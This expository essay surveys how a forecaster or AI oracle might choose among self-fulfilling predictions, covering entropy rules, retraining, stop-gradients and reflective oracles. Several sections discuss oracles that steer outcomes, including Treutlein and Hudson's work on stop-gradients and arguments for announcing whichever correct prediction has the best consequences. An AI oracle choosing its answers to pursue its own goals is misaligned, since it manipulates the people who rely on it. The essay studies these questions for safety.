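Shore and Johnson considered every method that minimises some function of the prior and the revised distribution, where the new information fixes or limits certain averages. They proved that any of these methods that satisfies all four axioms gives the same answers as minimising D(p||q). Roughly, subset independence reduces the function to a sum with one term for each outcome. Invariance then restricts each term to the form pᵢ h(pᵢ/qᵢ) for some function h. For unrelated systems the ratios pᵢ/qᵢ multiply, but system independence requires their contributions to add, so h must be a logarithm.

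System independence rules out some natural-looking alternatives to minimum cross-entropy. Suppose a forecaster believes two unrelated coins are fair, then learns that each lands heads 80 percent of the time. Revising the two forecasts separately gives a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of two tails. Minimum cross-entropy gives the same figure when applied to the four joint outcomes. Minimising the sum of squared differences from the prior instead gives 0.6 for two heads, 0.2 for each mixed result and 0 for two tails. That method implies that the coins can never both land tails, although nothing the forecaster learned connects them.

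The theorem is a strong reason to use relative entropy for revising beliefs, but a weaker one for choosing announcements. Its constraints are averages, while the founder's oracle chooses from a list of three numbers. The sequel, *Properties of cross-entropy minimization*, describes the method as inference about an unknown probability density, but the founder's chance of success is unknown only until the oracle chooses what to announce.

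The minimax argument extends to uneven priors. When the constraints are on averages, the player's best announcement in Doyle's game is the permitted distribution with the lowest relative entropy to the prior. Topsøe had also used a game to justify both maximum entropy and Kullback's method.

### The evidence of large samples

Another argument uses only ordinary probability theory. Suppose n independent outcomes come from the prior q. The chance that they occur with frequencies ν₁, ν₂ and so on is the number of possible sequences with those frequencies, multiplied by the probability of each sequence. Using Stirling's approximation again,

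(1/n) log P(ν) ≈ H(ν) + Σ νᵢ log qᵢ = −D(ν||q).

The chance of seeing the frequencies ν is therefore roughly exp(−nD(ν||q)). Sanov's theorem extends this to sets of frequencies. For suitable sets, the chance that the observed frequencies fall in the set shrinks at a rate that depends only on the member closest to q. As the proof in *Conditional Equi-concentration of Types* (Grendar, 2004) shows, n outcomes of m kinds can produce fewer than (n + 1)ᵐ different lists of frequencies. That number grows much more slowly than the individual probabilities shrink, so the most probable list in the set determines the rate.

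Suppose an observer learns that the frequencies did fall in the set. If the set is closed and convex, the frequencies almost certainly lie near the member closest to q. Vasicek proved this for known averages in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers* (1980), and Van Campenhout and Cover proved a matching result for a single outcome in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (1981). For example, if a fair die averages 4.5 over a very long run, the probabilities for any one of those rolls are close to the maximum entropy probabilities for that average. Minimum cross-entropy here follows from conditioning on what the observer has learned, without axioms of its own.

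These theorems do not cover the founder's fixed points, which are isolated numbers, but Grendar covers a set of just two distributions. If the sample size allows the frequencies to match them exactly, the closer one becomes overwhelmingly more likely as the sample grows, and two equally close ones share the probability equally. Suppose ten founders each have an independent 0.4 chance of success, and an observer learns only that one, eight or nine of them succeeded. The probabilities of these three results are then 77, 20 and 3 percent. With a hundred founders, ten successes would be about 68,000 times as likely as 80.

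An observer who had to guess which of these results came about by luck should therefore guess the lowest. But the founder's chance becomes 0.1 because the oracle announces that number, not by luck. The large-sample argument shows that relative entropy measures how surprising an outcome would be if the prior were true, but it is not a reason for the oracle to prefer the least surprising announcement.

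### Moving the world as little as possible

The best reason to apply the rule to fixed points is that an oracle should influence the outcome as little as possible. An oracle that must publish a correct answer cannot always avoid changing the outcome, but it can choose the answer that changes it least. If the prior predicts what would happen without an announcement, D(p||q) measures how far the announcement moves the outcome from that prediction. In the founder's case, D(p||q) is lowest at 0.1, so the oracle announces 0.1.

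Relative entropy also indicates how easily an oracle's influence can be detected. Suppose a statistician uses the results of n such startups to decide whether an oracle influenced them, with the risk of missing a real influence held fixed. The risk of a false alarm then falls roughly as exp(−nD(p||q)). Since D is 0.226 at 0.1 and 0.551 at 0.9, the statistician would need nearly two and a half times as many startups to detect announcements of 0.1 as announcements of 0.9. Van Campenhout and Cover likewise describe the closest permitted distribution as the one most difficult to distinguish from the initial distribution.

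The principle is most persuasive when the baseline is itself a fixed point. In the bank-run example, suppose the chance of a run would be 0.1, the lowest fixed point, if the newspaper printed nothing. Printing 0.1 then changes nothing, and its relative entropy to the baseline is 0, so minimum cross-entropy selection must choose it. Maximum entropy selects 0.6, but a forecaster whose job is to report on the bank has no obvious reason to print a number that makes a run six times as likely with no gain in accuracy.

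If someone removes 0.8 from the founder's list, maximum entropy leaves a tie between 0.1 and 0.9. The rule also breaks this tie, choosing 0.1 because it is closer to the baseline. The oracle can apply the rule without judging whether the startup deserves to succeed.

The founder might object that the prediction has not left things alone, since her chance has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. Relative entropy is smaller for a loss of 30 percentage points than for a gain of 40, regardless of how much each matters to her. It also measures only the change in the probability of the event she asked about. If an announcement of 0.1 led investors to abandon every similar company, the calculation would not include that effect. The fixed point with "least influence" in this sense may therefore be a poor guide to the oracle's influence on everything else.

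A principle of least influence also seems to recommend saying nothing. An oracle could predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, but that prediction, 0.4, would be wrong once people read it. Minimum cross-entropy selection makes sense only if the oracle has to publish an answer and the answer has to be correct.

### Which prior prediction?

To find where the choice changes, write the relative entropy for a single probability as

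D(p||q) = −H(p) − p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Two fixed points p and p′ are then equally close to the prior when

log(q/(1 − q)) = (H(p) − H(p′))/(p′ − p).

For 0.1 and 0.8, the right-hand side is −0.250, which gives q ≈ 0.438. For 0.8 and 0.9, it is 1.753, which gives q ≈ 0.852. The rule therefore selects 0.1 if the prior is below about 0.44, 0.9 if it is above about 0.85, and 0.8 if it is in between. The table compares five possible priors. The success rate of 0.2 is hypothetical.

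| Source of the prior | Prior | D at 0.1 | D at 0.8 | D at 0.9 | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of similar startups | 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.832 | 1.146 | 0.1 |
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0.226 | 0.335 | 0.551 | 0.1 |
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.8 |
| Average of the three fixed points | 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.092 | 0.226 | 0.8 |
| Oracle's expectation that it will announce 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.9 |

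The baseline fits the principle of least influence best, because it is what would have happened without the prediction, but it is also the hardest of these priors to define. Heitzig takes it to be the reaction to an empty answer, which can be read as a refusal to answer. But investors who see an oracle refuse may suspect bad news, so the refusal could itself influence them. If the forecaster instead imagines that the oracle doesn't exist, people in that world would have an incentive to build one and ask it the same question, as Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. The baseline therefore depends on whether the forecaster imagines a refusal or a world without the oracle. In the founder's case, an oracle that overestimated the baseline by four percentage points, at 0.44, would announce 0.8 and double her chance instead of cutting it by three quarters.

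A second candidate is the forecaster's private prediction. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a private prediction has no influence, so for them it was the same as the baseline. But if an oracle expects to publish its answer, its private prediction depends on what it plans to announce. If it plans to announce 0.9, its private prediction is 0.9, and the rule selects 0.9. The same is true of 0.1 and 0.8. If it thinks the three announcements are equally likely, its private prediction is their average, 0.6, and the rule selects 0.8, so it was wrong to think them equally likely. A private prediction can guide the choice only if the oracle forms it without considering its own announcement, and in that case the prediction is an estimate of the baseline.

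Using a simpler model's forecast as the prior avoids this circularity. The founder's oracle could use the success rate of earlier startups in the same industry, which anyone can check and which doesn't depend on the oracle's plans. But that rate may have little to do with this founder, so the selected prediction would be close to an industry average and possibly far from where her company was heading. Somebody must also choose the model, and a small difference in its forecast can change the announcement. A success rate of 0.43 would lead to an announcement of 0.1, and one of 0.45 to an announcement of 0.8.

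Rubi and Johannes suggest a related method, in which the oracle predicts what would happen if its own answer were replaced by a simpler oracle's answer or by a prior over its own outputs. This gives a unique answer without searching for fixed points, but they leave open which prior or simpler oracle to use. The answer can also be incorrect. If the simpler oracle predicts 0.4, the founder's oracle would calculate f(0.4) and announce about 0.31, after which her real chance would be about 0.23. Minimum cross-entropy selection uses the prior only to choose among correct answers, so a poor prior can lead to an unwelcome announcement but not a false one. Whether there is a special reason to use any particular prior is a separate question.

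### Reversing the order

Relative entropy is not symmetric, so a forecaster could instead choose the fixed point with the lowest D(q||p). D(p||q) is the expected extra log loss from predicting q when outcomes follow p, and D(q||p) is the expected extra log loss from predicting p when outcomes follow q. Once the oracle has announced a fixed point p, outcomes follow p, so D(p||q) is the better measure of how much the announcement has changed the distribution of outcomes. D(q||p) suits a forecaster who will be scored on what would have happened without the announcement.

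With the order reversed, the founder's figures are 0.311 at 0.1, 0.382 at 0.8 and 0.751 at 0.9, and the choice is still 0.1. The switch points move only slightly, to 0.42 and 0.855, so a baseline of 0.43 would now lead to an announcement of 0.8 instead of 0.1.

The order matters much more when a fixed point is at or near 0 or 1. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.3 and its fixed points include 0 and 0.9. In the usual order, the relative entropy is 0.357 for 0 and 0.794 for 0.9, so the forecaster would announce that the event is impossible. In the reversed order, 0 is infinitely far from the prior because it rules out an event that had some chance under the prior, so the forecaster would announce 0.9 instead.

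Even with a uniform prior, the order of the arguments can matter, as Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues discuss in *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*. The usual order maximises entropy, and the reversed order maximises the sum of the log probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, both select the fixed point closest to one half, but with three outcomes they can disagree. For example, the distribution (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) has higher entropy than (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) but a lower sum of log probabilities, because one of its probabilities is very close to 0.

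### Following a path from the prior

Game theorists have also used priors to choose among equilibria, but mostly as a place to start. The economist John Harsanyi described one such method in *The tracing procedure* (1975). Players begin with a common prior about what everyone will do and gradually replace it with what the others are actually planning. In the linear version, player i's payoff in an intermediate game is

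t uᵢ(δᵢ, δ₋ᵢ) + (1 − t) uᵢ(δᵢ, p₋ᵢ),

where δᵢ is the player's own strategy, δ₋ᵢ is what the others are planning and p₋ᵢ is what the prior predicts for them. At t = 0 each player simply responds to the prior. At t = 1 the players are in the original game, and the procedure selects the equilibrium at the end of a continuous path from one to the other.

Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, illustrates this with a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose the first of two actions, 3 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose the prior gives the first player an even chance of either action and gives the second player a 0.8 chance of the first action. The first player initially expects 0.8 from the first action and 0.6 from the second, and chooses the first. The second player expects 0.5 and 1.5, and chooses the second.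 As t increases, the clash starts to count. The first player becomes indifferent when

0.8(1 − t) = 3t + 0.6(1 − t),

which happens at t = 1/16. The second player would not have given way until t = 1/2, so the first player switches and both end up with 3.

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten showed that this procedure selects a single equilibrium in almost every game. But the result depends on the prior, and Liu proves that using any equilibrium as the prior selects that same equilibrium. Tracing therefore has the same weakness as an oracle that uses its planned announcement as its prior. Liu also proposes replacing the single prior with a set of priors, to reflect players' doubts about it. An oracle could similarly check every plausible baseline. If the founder's baseline is between 0.35 and 0.43, minimum cross-entropy always selects 0.1, but if the range extends to 0.45, the choice depends on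 the baseline.

A second method starts from the uniform distribution. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make mistakes, but they make worse mistakes less often. They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. At λ = 0, all actions are equally likely. The path of equilibria that starts there is called the principal branch, and as λ grows it normally leads to one Nash equilibrium. The game theory software Gambit follows this branch numerically, estimating each step from differential equations and then correcting the estimate.

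Take two hunters who can each catch a hare alone, worth 3, or try for a stag, worth 4 to each if both try and nothing to a hunter who tries alone. If x is the probability that each chooses the hare, the equilibrium condition is

log(x/(1 − x)) = λ(4x − 1).

Along the principal branch, x is 0.5 at λ = 0, about 0.72 at λ = 0.5 and about 0.94 at λ = 1, and approaches 1 as λ grows. The hunters end up with hares, although both would prefer the stag. Hunting hares is the "risk-dominant" equilibrium because the hare is the safer choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal. Theodore Turocy proved a general result of this kind in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* and noted that the path can be interpreted much like Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure.

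The principal branch starts at the distribution with the highest entropy but need not end at the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy. The hunters have a third Nash equilibrium, in which each tries for the stag with probability 0.75. It has more entropy than the other two, where both hunters' choices are certain, so it is also the closest to the uniform distribution in relative entropy. Maximum entropy and minimum cross-entropy with a uniform prior would both select it, but the principal branch ends at the equilibrium where both hunt hares.

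The same difference appears when an analogue of tracing is applied to the founder. Suppose that when the oracle announces p, the chance of success is t f(p) + (1 − t)q, where q is the prior and t measures how far people respond to the announcement instead of behaving as they would have anyway. With q = 0.4, the correct announcement is 0.4 at t = 0, about 0.32 at t = 0.5, about 0.2 at t = 0.8 and 0.1 at t = 1. Any other prior below 0.8 also leads to 0.1, and any prior above 0.8 leads to 0.9. A prior of 0.5 thus leads to 0.1 under tracing but to 0.8 under minimum cross-entropy selection.

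Heitzig makes a related objection to reporting an interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. The answer would change abruptly at the midpoint between two stable points, which has no bearing on how people react, instead of at the unstable point that separates them. Minimum cross-entropy selection has the same feature, because its switch points depend on distances and not on where f would move a mistaken forecast. Someone who cares mainly about the size of the change may not mind. With a baseline of 0.7, tracing would lower the founder's chance to 0.1, although announcing 0.8 would also be correct and would change it by only ten percentage points.

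## The case for letting learning and history decide

Tracing from a prior is only a calculation, but forecasters actually revise their predictions when outcomes prove them wrong. If they keep revising, they may arrive at one fixed point without anyone choosing it. On this view, the founder's oracle needs no rule about entropy. It should announce its best guess, see how the startups do, correct the figure and repeat.

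Suppose the oracle advises a series of founders in the same position, one cohort a year, and first announces the baseline of 0.4. About 31 percent of the first cohort succeed, so it announces 0.31 to the second. The success rates after that are 23, 17, 14, 12 and 11 percent, approaching 10. Since 0.8 is the unstable threshold, any first announcement below it leads to 0.1, and any above it leads to 0.9.

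### Repeated retraining

Correcting the figure in this way is the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied, applied to a single probability. If pₜ is the prediction in round t, the next one is whatever would have scored best on the outcomes of that round. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, that is the true probability:

pₜ₊₁ = argmaxₚ S(p, f(pₜ)) = f(pₜ).

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when learning and history decide, the fixed point depends on contingent facts such as where the process started, not on which fixed point would score best.

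Retraining's main practical advantage is that the forecaster doesn't need to know f. Both entropy rules require a complete list of fixed points, so the forecaster must estimate how people would react to announcements that nobody has ever made, whereas retraining uses only reactions to actual announcements. Retraining is also less sensitive to its starting point than minimum cross-entropy selection is to its prior, since a small error in the founder's baseline would not change where retraining ends.

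Full corrections can overshoot, as they do when a strong underdog effect gives f a slope of −1.5 at its only fixed point. A cautious forecaster can make only a fraction η of each correction. An error near the fixed point p\* is then multiplied in each round by

1 + η(f′(p\*) − 1).

With a slope of −1.5 and η = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5, so the error halves at each step instead of growing. At the founder's 0.8, the multiplier is 1.03, so the error still grows. Small steps prevent overshooting, but they can't make a forecaster settle on a threshold between two stable points.

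During retraining, the first cohort received a forecast of 0.4 when its real chance was 0.31, and several later cohorts also received wrong forecasts. Retraining can't correct the forecast for a founder whose case is unique, because there are no later cohorts. The oracle could avoid both problems by running through the sequence privately and announcing only the last number, but it would have to know f to do that, and then it could find the other fixed points too. Somebody must also pick the starting point, and a designer who knows that every start below 0.8 leads to 0.1 is in effect choosing 0.1 by starting at 0.4.

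Chance also matters, because real cohorts are finite. With 100 startups a year, an announcement of 0.9 produces a success rate that typically misses 90 percent by about three points, and retraining carries most of that error into the next year. Over time the forecast wanders about five points from 0.9, half the distance to the threshold at 0.8. A run of bad luck will eventually take it below the threshold, and from there it tends to drift down to 0.1. Returning from 0.1 would take far more luck, so in the long run the oracle would spend nearly all its time near 0.1, wherever it started.

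### Taking the outcome as given

Retraining leads to fixed points only if the forecaster improves its prediction while treating the outcome as given. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson express this condition as a stop-gradient, an instruction in machine learning software to treat some quantity as a constant when working out how to adjust a model. Here that quantity is q, the probability of the event.

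With the logarithmic score, a small increase in p changes the expected score at the rate

(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

Once this rate has been worked out, the forecaster sets q = f(p). The adjustment is upwards where the graph of f lies above the diagonal, downwards where it lies below, and zero at a fixed point. If the forecaster also counted its influence on q, the rate would have a second term:

f′(p) log(p/(1 − p)).

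At the founder's 0.9, this term is about 1.75. A forecaster without the stop-gradient would therefore keep raising its announcement past 0.9, giving up some accuracy for a more predictable outcome.

Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a stop-gradient could arise without anyone designing it. An AI system cannot influence the historical data it is trained on, so training doesn't reward it for influencing outcomes, and it may learn only to match its predictions to its beliefs. Training on live outcomes can have the same effect. If the system makes a prediction, sees one outcome and adjusts towards it, its average adjustment is the same as it would be with a stop-gradient.

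Other common methods undo the effect of the stop-gradient. Some algorithms try various predictions and reinforce those that score well, and each score reflects the prediction's effect on the outcome. A search that keeps the training run with the highest total score has the same flaw, even if every run uses a stop-gradient. Both methods tend towards performatively optimal predictions and away from fixed points.

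The stop-gradient guarantees honesty but doesn't by itself determine which honest answer the oracle gives. Treutlein and Hudson describe a game in which one part of an oracle picks p to maximise S(p, q) and the other picks q to match f(p). The game's equilibria are exactly the fixed points, which for the founder include 0.8.

A result about regret doesn't rule out 0.8 either. Regret, as Oesterheld and colleagues use the term, is how much better a forecaster would have scored by reporting the true probabilities, with the outcomes unchanged. They proved that, under mild conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if average prediction error does. But an oracle that announced 0.8 every year would have no regret, and neither would one that alternated between 0.1 and 0.9. The process of small corrections, together with the errors that start it, is what rules out 0.8.

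A market can approximate a stop-gradient. Suppose the published forecast is a weighted average of many traders' predictions, and each trader is scored with a proper scoring rule. If a trader with 1 percent of the weight shifts a prediction by ten points, the average moves by only a tenth of a point, so accuracy matters much more to that trader than influence does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market's equilibrium is then close to a fixed point, though again this does not determine which one.

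Treutlein and Hudson prefer oracles with a stop-gradient because these report their true beliefs and don't select a fixed point in pursuit of a goal. They expect these oracles to be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point is likely to be safe. Neither condition would help the founder much. She has three fixed points, and although two of them suit her, the process starting at her baseline leads to the third.

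### Reflective oracles

In computer science there is a purer version of the founder's problem, with no investors and nothing to estimate. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. In the definition by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, it receives a program M and a threshold p, and its answer O(M, p) obeys these rules:

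- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M returns 1 with a probability below p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to return 1, then do the opposite of what the answer implies, so any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and the rule permits both answers. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single reflective oracle exists for all such programs at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point argument, as did the 1954 proofs about public predictions.

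Take a program that returns the oracle's answer unchanged, M = O(M, 1/2), and let x be the probability that it returns 1. If x is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, which makes x equal to 1. If x is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0, which makes x equal to 0. If x is 1/2, the oracle may toss a fair coin, which keeps x at 1/2. The definition therefore allows x to be 0, 1/2 or 1.

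This freedom extends to games. Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who use a reflective oracle to find their best action will play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game has an oracle that produces it. The game between the two drivers who meet on a road without rules has three equilibria, so a different oracle produces each one.

Later work makes reflective oracles more useful but does not remove the freedom to choose among them. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) say the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for players reasoning about each other. They show that an ordinary computer can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle, although it may not be possible to tell when they have. Players with access to the oracle can then learn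 an approximate Nash equilibrium even when they don't know the rules of the game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles in a theory of agents that predict themselves along with their surroundings, and finds the probability behind the oracle's answers by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies how well a forecaster with such an oracle can learn if it weighs every hypothesis that a program with access to the oracle can express, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The forecaster's total log loss is at most K log 2 more than that of any hypothesis with a K-bit description, or about 69 more for a 100-bit description. It can also learn partial regularities, such as every second digit repeating the one before it in a sequence whose other digits follow no rule.

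That is a strong guarantee, but Kusum fixes the oracle at the outset, as do the other two works in their learning results. The program that returns the oracle's answer already has a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1 when learning begins, and the forecaster learns which. In the founder's case, this would be like learning from experience which number an oracle always announces, but not why it gives that number.

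A logical inductor leaves a similar choice open. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced this algorithm in 2016 to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences not yet proved or refuted. The probabilities behave like market prices, and the defining condition is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Suppose a sentence states that the inductor's probability for it on a certain day is above one half. A price near 1 makes the sentence true, and a price near 0 makes it false. Traders can't profit by betting against either price, so the condition permits both. A particular inductor does give a definite answer, but which one depends on how its designers initially weighted the trading strategies.

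### Taylor's counterexample

Training rewards good scores, but when definitions leave the choice open, it may not settle on the fixed point with the best score. Jessica Taylor, one of the three inventors of reflective oracles, gave a counterexample in which a program queries the oracle about whether the program's chance of returning 1 is above 0.3. If the answer is yes, the program returns 1 with probability 0.9, and if the answer is no, it returns 0.

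Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then returns 1 with probability 0.9x. There are two stable oracles. With x = 0, the program always returns 0, so the outcome is certain and the log loss is 0. With x = 1, the program returns 1 nine times in ten, and the expected log loss is 0.325. (There is also an unstable oracle with x = 1/3, where the program's chance is exactly 0.3.) A process that looked for the lowest log loss would end at x = 0. Taylor's process works differently:

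1. Start with x = 0.5 and run the program a million times. It returns 1 in about 45 percent of the runs.
2. Since 45 percent is above 30 percent, the data imply that the oracle should always answer yes, which means x = 1.
3. Move x one hundredth of the way towards 1, to 0.505.
4. Run the program another million times with the new x, and repeat.

The program now returns 1 slightly more often, so the next correction is also upwards. After n rounds x is 1 − 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.82 after 100 rounds and 0.99 after 400. The process converges to the self-fulfilling answer with the worse log loss. It never compares the two losses, 0 and 0.325. Each step only moves the oracle towards the answer that fits the latest data, which come from the present oracle.

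The opposing argument is that training adjusts an oracle only indirectly, through a large neural network. A network that predicts well in self-referential situations must contain some procedure for finding fixed points. Training shapes that procedure too, and one that finds predictable fixed points will have a lower loss than one that finds uncertain ones. Taylor replied that a model with only one adjustable number, as in her example, would still go to x = 1.

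A single training run of small corrections does not favor predictable outcomes, but developers who train many models and keep the best may reintroduce an incentive to seek them. Suppose an engineer trains 300 copies of Taylor's oracle from starting points spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 200 start above 1/3 and end at x = 1, and about 100 end at x = 0. If the engineer keeps only the copy with the lowest loss, it will be one that ended at x = 0. Oesterheld and colleagues see this flaw in searches over training runs.

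### Stable points against entropy

A learning process and an entropy rule can lead to different predictions even when they start from the same forecast. The table uses each starting forecast both as the learning process's first prediction and as the prior for minimum cross-entropy selection. For Taylor's program, x = 0.5 corresponds to a 0.45 chance of returning 1.

| Case | Starting forecast | Maximum entropy | Minimum cross-entropy | Learning |
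|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Founder | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Program that returns the oracle's answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Taylor's program | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Maximum entropy selects an unstable point in every row. For the program that returns the oracle's answer, it selects a probability of 0.5, although an estimate of 0.51 would immediately make the correct answer 1. With a prior of 0.6, minimum cross-entropy selects a prediction of 0.8 for the founder, whereas under repeated re-prediction from 0.6 the prediction falls through 0.54, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.29 toward 0.1.

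For the founder, the two methods disagree when the prior is between 0.44 and 0.85, where the rule selects 0.8 and learning almost never does. They would still disagree if 0.8 were removed from the list. The rule would then select 0.1 for priors below 0.5 and 0.9 for priors above it, while learning would still lead to 0.1 from priors below 0.8 and to 0.9 from priors above it. With a prior of 0.6, the rule would select 0.9 and learning would lead to 0.1, a larger disagreement than before.

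How much this counts against the entropy rules depends on how the forecaster works. A small error at 0.8 matters little for an oracle that estimates f and solves f(p) = p afresh each time. If its estimate of f is half a percentage point too high there, its solution will be about three points too low, but announcing that solution will still produce a chance within about half a point of it.

A forecaster can even learn an unstable point, but only by correcting in the wrong direction, raising the forecast whenever the success rate comes in below it. In the founder's case, small corrections of this kind lead to 0.8 from any starting forecast between 0.1 and 0.9. But such a forecaster would respond to evidence of overconfidence by becoming more confident, and the public would probably not trust it. Stability is therefore a good reason to reject the entropy rules' choice if the forecaster or its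 readers learn from the record in the ordinary way, but a weak one if the oracle knows f and makes only one prediction.

### How people settle on one equilibrium

Experiments with people test whether forecasts converge as the theory of re-prediction implies, and whether anything besides the starting point decides where they end up. In the learning-to-forecast experiments of the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues, participants only predict the price of an asset, usually for about 50 rounds, and computerised traders turn their predictions into a market price. In a typical design, an average dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5 percent give

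price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The only fixed point is 60, and the slope is about 0.95. If everyone forecasts 80, the price is 79, so a forecast far from the fixed point can be nearly right. If participants simply repeated the last price, the distance to 60 would halve about every 14 rounds. Instead, the experiments regularly produce large bubbles because participants extrapolate. When they see the price rising, they forecast a further rise, and their forecasts push the price up. Participants under time pressure used simpler forecasting methods that are less prone to bubbles. When experimenters ran the markets for many more rounds, prices eventually tended towards the fixed point. The evidence supports convergence in the long run, but a real market might not stay the same for that long.

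These markets have only one fixed point, but Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, studied games with several equilibria. Groups of nine repeatedly chose whole numbers from 1 to 7, and each player earned more by choosing close to the group's median. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. The experiment tested whether groups would move to the equilibrium with the highest payoff, play safe, or follow precedent. Every group followed precedent, keeping its first-round median through all the later rounds, which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil attributed to "the historical accident of the initial median". Maximum entropy could not have predicted which number a group would settle on, because all seven of these equilibria are certain outcomes and so have zero entropy.

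Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, notes that the players in these games knew the payoffs and were uncertain only about each other's choices. Ignorance of the payoffs therefore can't explain why they failed to reach a better equilibrium. This is good evidence that history can decide which equilibrium players reach, but also a reason to be cautious about letting it decide, since the result may be a worse equilibrium.

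The closest laboratory match to the founder is an economy with three equilibria and an unstable one in the middle. In Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, participants played firms that forecast how many workers other firms would hire, and each firm was more productive when the others hired more. If all firms expect average employment N, each will hire the square of its productivity, which is

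- 2.5² = 6.25 workers when N is at most 11.5,
- (N − 9)² workers when N is between 11.5 and 13, and
- 4² = 16 workers when N is at least 13.

The fixed points are 6.25, 12.54 and 16. The slope at the middle one is about 7, so errors there grow about sevenfold each round. An expectation of 12.6 leads to 12.96, then 15.7, then 16, while an expectation of 12.5 leads to 12.25, then 10.6, then 6.25.

In each round the experimenters also announced a forecast of low or high employment, chosen at random. Some groups ignored the announcements and appeared to settle at the low or the high level. Others followed them and moved between the two levels, even when their pay depended on profits and they would have earned more by staying at the high level. When pay depended on accurate forecasting instead, their forecasts were closer to the equilibrium the announcement indicated. The outcomes Arifovic and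 colleagues describe involve the two stable levels, as the theory of learning predicts.

Announcements had a similar effect in an earlier experiment with traders. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, set up markets with a high-price equilibrium that favored some traders and a low-price equilibrium that favored others. A public announcement determined the equilibrium in every session where traders submitted orders without seeing anyone else's and a single price cleared the market. It did so in fewer than half of the sessions where traders could watch bids and offers as they arrived. The wording also mattered, because an announcement worked only if traders shared an understanding of what it meant.

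Experience can give meaning to an otherwise meaningless signal. Arifovic and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Ramon Marimon and others in which a coloured square blinked on participants' screens. The square had no effect of its own, but during a training period the experimenters paired it with real changes in the market that made prices rise and fall. After the real changes stopped, prices kept fluctuating with the square, though less strongly and with signs of fading towards the end.

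These results complicate the proposal to let history decide for the founder. Players followed precedent in the number games, where nobody made announcements, but a random announcement often moved a whole group from one equilibrium to another. Investors who trusted the founder's oracle would probably respond to its answer the same way, especially if they couldn't watch each other invest. The first number it published would then start the later history, and the oracle would still need a reason for choosing that number.

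## The case for choosing by consequences

In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a king who keeps a captive adviser. Each morning the adviser reads a prisoner's file, and a mind reader finds out how likely the adviser thinks it is that the prisoner will die. The king then has the prisoner executed with that probability, so any probability the adviser settles on is correct. Under maximum entropy selection, the adviser would always settle on one half, and about half the prisoners would die whatever was in their files. Reaber suggests that after many mornings the adviser might start to see the job as deciding each prisoner's fate.

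On this view, choosing a prediction is an act like any other, so a forecaster should announce whichever correct prediction would have the best consequences. Reaber applies this to an influential blogger who wants a candidate to win but also wants to predict honestly. The blogger should presumably predict the largest vote share for the candidate that would come true, unless saying nothing would help more. An oracle that cared only about the founder's success would likewise announce 0.9.

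### Believing the best of the correct predictions

Alex Mennen, developing an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, made a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose a placebo cures people who expect it to work, even if they know it is a placebo. A patient will be right whether they expect a cure or expect no cure, so they may as well expect a cure and recover. In general, Mennen advises believing the fixed point with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the values of the possible outcomes.

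Ordinary decisions are a special case. If people always do what they believe they will do, every belief about their own next action is self-fulfilling, and choosing the best fixed point means choosing the best action. The argument also applies to games such as the stag hunt. A hunter whose partner knows her plans and responds in his own interest would expect both of them to hunt the stag, which is worth 4 to each, whereas the principal branch led them to hares worth 3. Mennen is less sure what happens if both hunters choose their beliefs by their consequences.

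Someone who cares about consequences might ask why the choice should be limited to fixed points. If the oracle announced that the founder was certain to succeed, her chance of success would be 0.95, higher than at any fixed point. Mennen replies that a person cannot choose a belief on these grounds. Anyone who adopts a belief of 1 because it leads to a chance of 0.95 really believes 0.95, and that belief leads to a chance of about 0.93.

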